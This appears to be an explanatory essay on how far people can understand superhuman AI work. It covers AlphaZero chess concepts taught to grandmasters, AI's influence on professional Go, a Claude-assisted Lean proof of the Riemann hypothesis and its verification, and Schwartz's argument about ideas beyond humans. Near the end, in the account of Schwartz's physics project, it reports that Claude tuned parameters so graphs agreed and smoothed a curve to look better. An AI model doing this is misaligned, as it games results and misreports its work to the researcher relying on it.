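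For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activity that is at least as strong in the chosen line at every step:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the activity in the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the activity in a rejected one. The inequality reverses for plans that avoid something. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few neurons.

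They then kept only the concepts that another AI system could learn. For each concept, they collected example positions and chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved significantly less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

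To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 both.

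Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
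| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The study was small, with four people and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves, although the researchers think players this strong look for such moves anyway.

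One puzzle shows what a player could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the extra bishop move was not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had still been on h7.

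A player who knows this can explain the bishop move and predict what happens if the pawn is elsewhere, which is close to understanding it. But a second puzzle for the same concept looks very different, with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. He may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet name.

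### What the selection leaves out

The study can show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but not how many, because of how the researchers chose the concepts. They showed grandmasters only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Any ideas that are beyond people are probably among the concepts it couldn't learn. But the 97.6% is not an estimate of how many such ideas there are, since many of the original candidates stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

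The student is also an odd stand-in for a person, because it has the same design as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training. The method misses ideas that don't correspond to a single direction, and it looks for only one concept behind each plan. The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with games people have played, which don't fully reflect what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock.

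### How professional Go changed

Evidence from Go covers a whole profession over many years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program:

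quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the human's move)

If the Go program KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning with its own move and 49% with the human's, the human's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. The average score of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also found the move in each game where the sequence of play first differed from every earlier game in the database. These new moves began to come earlier in the game, and their quality improved. Before 2016, they scored on average 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09, because other moves had improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11.

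Go players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games have diverged from all previous games by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's best move, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't show that players understand the reasons for their better moves. Someone can pick up a general habit from a program, such as giving more weight to the centre of the board, and use it well in new positions without being able to justify it. The tests also rely on KataGo's evaluations, so they may favour players whose style has become more like KataGo's. But KataGo beats all of these players, so its evaluations are probably right in most cases.

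A natural experiment supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also summarises a study that found younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. Players had changed their openings much more in the early twentieth century. These results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because Beheim mainly studied the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues studied the first sixty.

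In both chess and Go, self-taught programs have also arrived at many of the openings people already used. Beheim takes this as a sign of how well people had collectively explored these games over the centuries. He adds that AlphaGo's play would have been far more revolutionary to players in 1916 than in 2016. So how alien a program seems depends partly on when people encounter it.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a baffling machine move comes from AlphaGo, which preceded AlphaZero and learned partly from human games. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory, but he won only one game.

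On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer it, according to Go Magic, a Go teaching site. One of AlphaGo's creators, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

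Go players can now explain the move in terms that any experienced player can follow, without new vocabulary. Pressing down on a stone from the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth, which players had traditionally thought was too much to give up. AlphaGo gave up that territory in return for influence over the centre.

The explanation is still incomplete. It describes the trade, but whether the trade was worth making depended on the other stones on the board, and AlphaGo determined that using its search and its learned estimates of who was winning. A player who learned only the explanation wouldn't know when to copy the move.

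### Copying the programs and still losing to them

Brinkmann and colleagues note that human moves have become much more like the programs' since 2017, and suggest that people may be copying AI solutions and passing them on. Beheim reports that Go students often hear that a program has found a better reply than the usual one. A student can adopt the new reply just because the program prefers it, and even stronger players may not be able to justify it except by citing the win rate the program displays.

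Players also did this before there were strong programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised an opening move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. Copying a program has its own risk, however, because superhuman Go programs have turned out to have blind spots that nobody foresaw.

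People who study the programs also remain far weaker than them. Beheim cites an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, while no human has passed 3,900. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

Schut and colleagues list three reasons a program can be superhuman. It may calculate more, reason differently with familiar ideas, or have ideas that people lack. A player who had grasped every idea in AlphaZero's network would still be unable to check millions of positions for each move. The gap in strength is therefore a poor measure of how many of the program's ideas are beyond people.

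Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that move 37 of the match signalled that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Schut and colleagues think their way of finding and teaching concepts could be extended to other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. Chess suited it unusually well because grandmasters already learn from puzzles and a computer can score their answers at once. In biology, AI models find patterns that researchers often can't interpret. Checking whether someone had learned a new concept there could take months of experiments, and the researchers might first have to invent words for the concept.

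## How far do mathematicians understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

In mathematics, unlike biology, a computer can check a new result at once, even if nobody understands it. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's model Claude in November 2026. Other mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. Two weeks later, they understood its outline and some of its main ideas, but nobody had written a complete account that a person could read.

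### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except 1 and themselves. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but a formula predicts roughly how many primes there are up to any given number. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, the primes never stray too far from this estimate. The error up to any number *x* stays within roughly the square root of *x*, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. Up to one million, the formula gives about 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

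Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum has a finite value when *s* is greater than 1, and the function can be extended in a standard way to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis says that these other zeros all have real part ½. Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height depends on the zero's real part. When *x* is a trillion, a zero with real part ½ gives a wave on the scale of a million, while one with real part 0.6 would give one on the scale of 16 million.

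Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was also one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems.

### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, the most widely used language for formal proofs, without a paper. In a four-page note, he says that he and Claude had been working together for months, and that he had found a simpler "toy" problem in which two quite different ideas combined well. He says he guided the work to a similar situation for the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a central suggestion about how to construct the argument and with technical mastery of theories that he knows only slightly. Some entries in his timeline paraphrase Claude's summaries of these contributions,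 and he warns that these entries may make no sense.

Alpöge did not understand the whole proof when he released it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reported on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many people took this figure as a measure of how far the proof was beyond human understanding. Alpöge withdrew the figure three days later. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge called it a joke and said he had made the text as long as possible because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still several times longer than the famously long proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up more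 than 10,000 journal pages. But Alpöge said he would bet that most of his proof was unnecessary.

### How Lean certified the proof

A Lean proof consists of definitions and theorems, each built from earlier ones. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed list of logical rules. For example, if earlier lines establish that every even number above 2 has a factor other than 1 and itself, and that 10 is an even number above 2, the kernel accepts the conclusion that 10 has such a factor. It rejects any step that does not follow, however plausible, and the check does not require anyone to know why the author took the step.

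The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote eight days before Alpöge's release.

**The formal statement must match the intended theorem.** Buzzard's post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the example is false. Some statements are very hard to check for such errors. To confirm that a recent Lean proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

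The Riemann hypothesis was much easier, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published an account of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's argument. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there.

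Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and wrote the statements of that hypothesis specially for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of the statements use "less than" to exclude exceptions on the edge of the region, and would be false with "less than or equal to". No machine can decide whether such a statement matches what mathematicians mean, so a person has to read it.

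**The code has to compile.** Lean must process all 175,187 files without an error. This took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Dozens of people compiled the code independently and got the same file of raw proof steps.

**The code has to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, not a different statement with the same name.** A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could redefine "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 = 1. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge's code proves. One of these tools, Comparator, checks that every definition behind the statement is identical in both places, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms,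 since a proof could otherwise assume the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. Alpöge's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

**The proof has to be valid and not rely on a fault in the checker.** This is a real concern because Lean's developers found a fault in its kernel earlier in 2026. The communities ran several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results, including a run in which one checker accepted about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. A few older checkers could not read the file, but none rejected the proof.

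People therefore had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. The remaining risks are that all the checkers share a fault or that the experts misread a definition they had examined carefully, and both seem extremely unlikely.

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, but when about ninety volunteers and their AI agents translated it into Lean, they found 293 statements that were false as printed (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

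### The main ideas

Mathematicians know the outline of Alpöge's proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that experts understand well. The estimate gives an upper bound on a certain weighted sum over the primes. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would add an oscillation to the sum large enough to exceed this bound, so there is no such zero. The zeros are also symmetric about real part ½, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. This rules out zeros with real part below ½ as well, so all of them must have real part exactly ½.

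The hard estimate develops a way of putting an upper limit on the number of primes that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. For example, the number of ways to choose 10 objects from 20 is 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756, where 20! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 20. Any prime between 10 and 20 divides the top of the fraction but not the bottom, so it divides 184,756. If there were five such primes, their product would also divide 184,756. But five different whole numbers between 11 and 20 multiply to at least 360,360, which is too large. So there are at most four primes between 10 and 20, and there are exactly four: 11, 13, 17 and 19.

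This argument compares the size of a number with what divides it. Alpöge and Claude's proof does the same with large families of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. One part of the proof shows that certain forms are small and highly divisible. Another shows that they can't be too small, which is a more elaborate version of the fact that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 in size. Comparing the two results gives the upper bound on the sum over primes.

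Chebyshev's method on its own gives a much weaker bound than the Riemann hypothesis requires. Alpöge took the idea for strengthening it from Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simpler proof of a related hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has a zero at 2 that counts three times, because the polynomial and its first two derivatives are zero there. A polynomial of degree 120 has at most 120 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero that counts ten times, there can be at most 12 solutions.

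Applying this to the primes would involve something like differentiating whole numbers, which has no obvious meaning. The proof instead uses theta lifts, an established way to turn one automorphic form into another. Each lift in a chain serves in place of one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to *x*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* lifts. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

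A toy inequality shows why this length might work. A longer chain of *m* lifts multiplies the error *R* that the proof is trying to limit, but it also adds costs that grow with the square of *m*. Leaving out all the constants and technical factors, suppose that

*m* × *R* ≤ *x* + *m*²

so that *R* ≤ *x*/*m* + *m*. If *x* is a million, a chain of 10 lifts only shows that *R* is at most 100,010. A chain of 100,000 lifts gives the same limit, because the costs have grown too large. A chain of 1,000 lifts, the square root of a million, gives a limit of 2,000. The best choice of length therefore produces an error on the scale of √*x*, which is what the Riemann hypothesis requires.

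A reader can follow this sketch without being able to reconstruct the proof. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the forms are as small and as divisible as the argument needs. This takes results from many branches of number theory, and Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two of the most advanced of those branches.

### Making the proof shorter

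Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument itself makes up only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest builds the tools for it, including much established mathematics that Mathlib didn't contain.

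On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite with about 76,000 lines of code. Including comments and blank lines, it has 113,000 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original's 17 million. An ordinary computer can compile it in one or two hours.

Five days of rewriting removed nearly all of the proof's length. The result can't be reliably converted into pages, because a line of Lean can hold a trivial step or a dense one. Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics, but that calculation uses the figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge had withdrawn. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310.

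Shorter code is also not always easier to read. Sernau's team released a second version for human readers, with more documentation and a clearer structure. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact version.

### Making the proof readable

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, started writing a guide to the proof as soon as it came out. The second version, dated 22 November, is a 265-page working draft that he wrote with the help of Claude and two other AI systems (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It covers only the zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory.

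The guide shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, the upper bound on a sum over primes, and two estimates that the guide proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses without proving any of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so this doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. However, someone who has read all 265 pages has followed the argument from those thirteen hypotheses to the Riemann hypothesis but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

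Other accounts have appeared since. McBurnett lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Claude drafted Adriazola's account, which states exactly which steps it takes on trust.

| Version | Date | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 20 November | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | No, thirteen hypotheses unproved |
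| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's outline | By 30 November | 45 pages | No, an outline |
| Adriazola's account | By 30 November | 73 pages | No, some steps taken on trust |

Every complete version is in Lean and far too long to read comfortably, and every version short enough to read has gaps.

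In a news report of 24 November, the day before the short version appeared, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). Mathematicians can explain the role of the lifts and why the chain has the length it does, so the remark may now be too strong if it means they know nothing about why the argument works. It is still accurate if it means they can't explain the hard estimate without referring to the code.

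On 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published three days later, says hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre. So experts are already teaching one another about the proof, although the turnout mainly shows how much they want to understand it.

Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems, which may be a sign of deeper understanding. The extension so far depends on three published theorems being correct. But Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems, so the extension is weaker evidence of how well people understand the method.

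Mathematicians have also checked an earlier proof before fully understanding it. Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, still had doubts about one of his own proofs and asked for a formal check. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze, however, had written his proof for people and could answer questions about it. Nobody can yet answer questions about the whole of Alpöge and Claude's proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

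### Was it a brute-force search?

If Claude found the proof by trying huge numbers of combinations, there might be no central idea for anyone to understand. The neuroscientist Tony Zador argues for something like this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, where he compares the approach with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. He sees a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and thinks an AI system trained on the literature of every field can search that tree more widely than any person.

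To illustrate this, Zador mapped the steps of five Lean proofs, two by AI and three by people, onto 35 fields of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the broadest. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Zador notes that he isn't a mathematician and that software sorted the steps, mostly by file and theorem names.

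The map supports the claim that the proof is unusually broad. It is much weaker evidence of brute force, because it shows only the path that succeeded, not how many others Claude tried. A person who knew all 12 fields might have taken the same path. The map also describes a proof far longer than necessary, and the 76,000-line version might be spread differently across the fields.

Literal brute force is also implausible because there are too many possible arguments. If there were 1,000 plausible moves at each step, there would be 10³⁰ ten-step arguments, and going through them at Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second would take about 160 trillion years. Claude must have ruled out nearly all possible arguments without trying them. Even Deep Blue relied partly on expert knowledge, and AlphaZero, whose network guides its search, is a closer comparison to Claude.

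Alpöge's account also describes specific ideas that people can discuss and learn, such as imitating repeated zeros with a chain of lifts. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which Go players can now explain. Zador observes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, people trying to understand it already have most of the vocabulary they need.

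### Two proofs that people understood sooner

AI systems settled two other well-known problems that autumn, and experts understood the results much faster. The first concerned 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method must, in the worst cases, take time that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*.

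In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by one of its AI systems, with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The refutation is a method whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, however small. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

One probable reason is that a single method is enough to refute a claim that no such method exists. Researchers can take that method apart, replace one component and see whether the rest still works. To understand the Riemann proof, by contrast, they have to see how a long chain of estimates fits together, and changing one estimate may affect many others.

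The second problem was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, which the company Physical Superintelligence proved in early November using an Anthropic model. Roughly, the conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. It says that if the value varies noticeably across random inputs, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read that input first and repeat the process. So for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

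AI also found this proof, and it too came with a certificate from Lean, so neither AI discovery nor machine checking explains why the Riemann proof is harder to understand. These two problems show that people can sometimes fully understand an AI system's solution to a problem they hadn't been able to solve, and can sometimes improve on it.

How well a proof is written also affects how easily mathematicians can understand it. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a complaint that most of the AI-written papers OpenAI had released in October were hard to read even for experts. Claude produced a better-written version of one of the papers when someone asked for it. So part of the difficulty came from how the papers presented their arguments, and another AI system could reduce it.

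### Length and unfamiliar ideas

Much of the difficulty of the original Riemann proof was its length, and Sernau's team cut most of that length in less than a week. The tools that Mathlib lacked took up a great deal of code, but a specialist may already know the theory behind them and need only a textbook reference. For such a reader, the proof is much shorter than its line count suggests.

The proof's breadth is an obstacle to understanding it, separate from its length or any unknown concepts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Each part is familiar to somebody, but perhaps no single person is an expert in all of them. Mathematicians can divide the work and explain their parts to one another. This will be slow, but nothing suggests that it is impossible.

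Using about √*x* theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros seems to be a new idea, but it combines existing concepts. Number theorists could discuss it from the first day because Alpöge had described it in a few sentences. Nobody has yet reported a concept in the proof that mathematicians are unable to learn. Two weeks is too short a time to be sure, especially as the readable accounts leave the hard estimate unfinished.

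The proof may get much shorter, as some earlier proofs have. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to give an almost complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages. Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the Riemann hypothesis and that any real difficulty is a sign of this. If he is right, someone may eventually find a definition that replaces much of the chain of lifts with a short argument. Readers would then have to learn that definition instead of following the long proof.

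## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

Mathematicians may eventually understand all of the Riemann proof, but Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, thinks AI systems could come to have ideas that no human being can learn. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, gives an argument with roughly these steps:

1. AI models gain capacity far faster than brains evolved, so they will soon pass the human brain and keep growing.
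2. A network that identifies particles always does better than the readable quantities people extract from it.
3. This gap will widen as networks improve.
4. So machines may use concepts that no human being can ever understand.

Schwartz doesn't think people should mind. He writes that they can admire such machines much as they admire athletes who do things they can't.

### Comparing networks with brains

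Schwartz compared a network's weights, or parameters, with synapses, the connections between brain cells. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, a cat's about 10 trillion and a honeybee's about a billion. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, while similar models a few years earlier had about 100 million. Schwartz estimated that models were growing tenfold every year, whereas our ancestors' brains took ten million years to triple in size. He expected language models to reach 100 trillion parameters within a few years.

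Anna Golubeva replied to Schwartz in *On interpretability in AI* (2022). She doubts that a weight and a synapse are comparable units, and points to research that likened one synapse to an entire multi-layer network. She adds that a model's abilities also depend on the amount and quality of its training data.

Models whose size is public have not kept growing tenfold a year. Three more years at that rate would have produced a model with 540 trillion weights in 2025, but Kimi K2, one of the largest open models of that year, had about one trillion. Models still became much more capable. The chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search has 270 million weights, about a quarter of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. So AI can outperform people without first matching the brain's number of connections, and Schwartz's forecast doesn't depend on that comparison.

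But even if the forecast about capacity is correct, it would not show that there are ideas no human could understand. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, yet it uses no concepts that people lack. Schwartz needs his particle example to connect greater ability with unfamiliar concepts.

### What the particle classifier shows

The example is the top quark, an unstable particle that breaks up almost at once and leaves a spray of other particles in a detector. Physicists traditionally looked for signs they understood, such as evidence of a W boson, one of the particles a top quark decays into. A neural network trained on simulated sprays, with no knowledge of physics built in, identifies top quarks significantly better. Researchers can extract a handful of readable quantities from the network, but Schwartz says the full network always outperforms those quantities. He thinks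 this margin is the key to the network's power and reflects a qualitatively different way of understanding the data.

The margin could also come from a very large number of clues that are each easy to understand. Suppose each clue is right 52% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of nine clues would then be right about 55% of the time, and the majority of 2,501 about 98%. A person could understand any one of the clues, but no short list of them would be as accurate as the full set. The obstacle to understanding would be the number of parts, as it seems to be in a language model, where thousands of readable neurons contribute to a single token.

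The network learned from simulations, so some of its advantage may come from quirks of the simulator rather than from physics. Golubeva describes a medical network that classified one laboratory's X-rays well and another's badly, because it relied largely on the first laboratory's markers in the margins of the images. Such a network might beat every medically meaningful measurement on the first laboratory's images without containing any deeper medical knowledge.

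When Schwartz wrote, physicists had already matched a network's performance on a closely related task using quantities people can understand. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2021), Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson started with a network that classified particle sprays better than six standard quantities did. They searched a large family of formulas for ones that ranked the sprays as the network did, focusing on pairs that the existing quantities ranked differently from the network. They found a type of quantity that specialists had overlooked and that had a physical interpretation. With it added, the set of readable quantities performed as well as the network. "Always" is therefore too strong, although a network that chooses between two answers is a much easier case than a language model.

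Schwartz claims that the gap will widen but gives no measurements to support this. The gap can shrink quickly for individual results. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic posted its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with the label "Human understanding: some parts". The next day, on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recommended a simpler account by Ryan O'Donnell. He also mentioned that Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed a new consequence for another model of computation. Using a result elsewhere is one sign of understanding it. A month later, Cook reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). But people could eventually understand each result and still fall behind if machines produced new ones faster than people could study them.

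Schwartz also suggests that physicists value symmetries largely because symmetries make physics simpler for human minds, and that machines may have more powerful concepts. However, symmetries also help machines, as in the particle physics problems that Cranmer described. This is evidence that some human concepts are useful partly because of how the world is, so a very different learner might have reason to use them too.

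### Schwartz's later work with AI

Schwartz has since tried doing physics with an AI system, as he describes in *vibe physics*. He spent two weeks in December 2025 using only text prompts to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from colliding electrons and positrons. The calculation was meant to correct the prediction at one point in the distribution he was studying, where the standard approximations break down. He estimates the work would have taken him three to five months without AI.

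Claude produced a professional-looking draft after three days, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make graphs agree and smoothed a curve to make it look better. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to find the error, and Claude corrected it after a short prompt. He had to check every step, which he could do because he had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

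The project therefore doesn't test his 2022 argument, but it does show a physicist learning from an AI system's work. He says he is "constantly learning". He now summarises the earlier article more mildly, as claiming that transferring understanding between biological and artificial intelligence would become a fundamental challenge, but his forecast for AI hasn't softened. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a conference slide on which he wrote that AI would keep getting better at physics and "We will not". He expects AI to outperform people in every field in about ten years, and he imagines theoretical physics surviving much as French literature does, for people who enjoy it.

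Schwartz rated the 2025 models as equal to a second-year graduate student, but that rating is already out of date. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test made from unpublished results that would each take leading physicists about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the problems. Physicists had already solved all of them, so the high score is evidence of the model's ability, but not evidence that it has ideas that no human could understand.

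### Can a machine that understands always explain?

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, take nearly the opposite view to Schwartz, who was partly replying to them. They adopt a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which says that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much.

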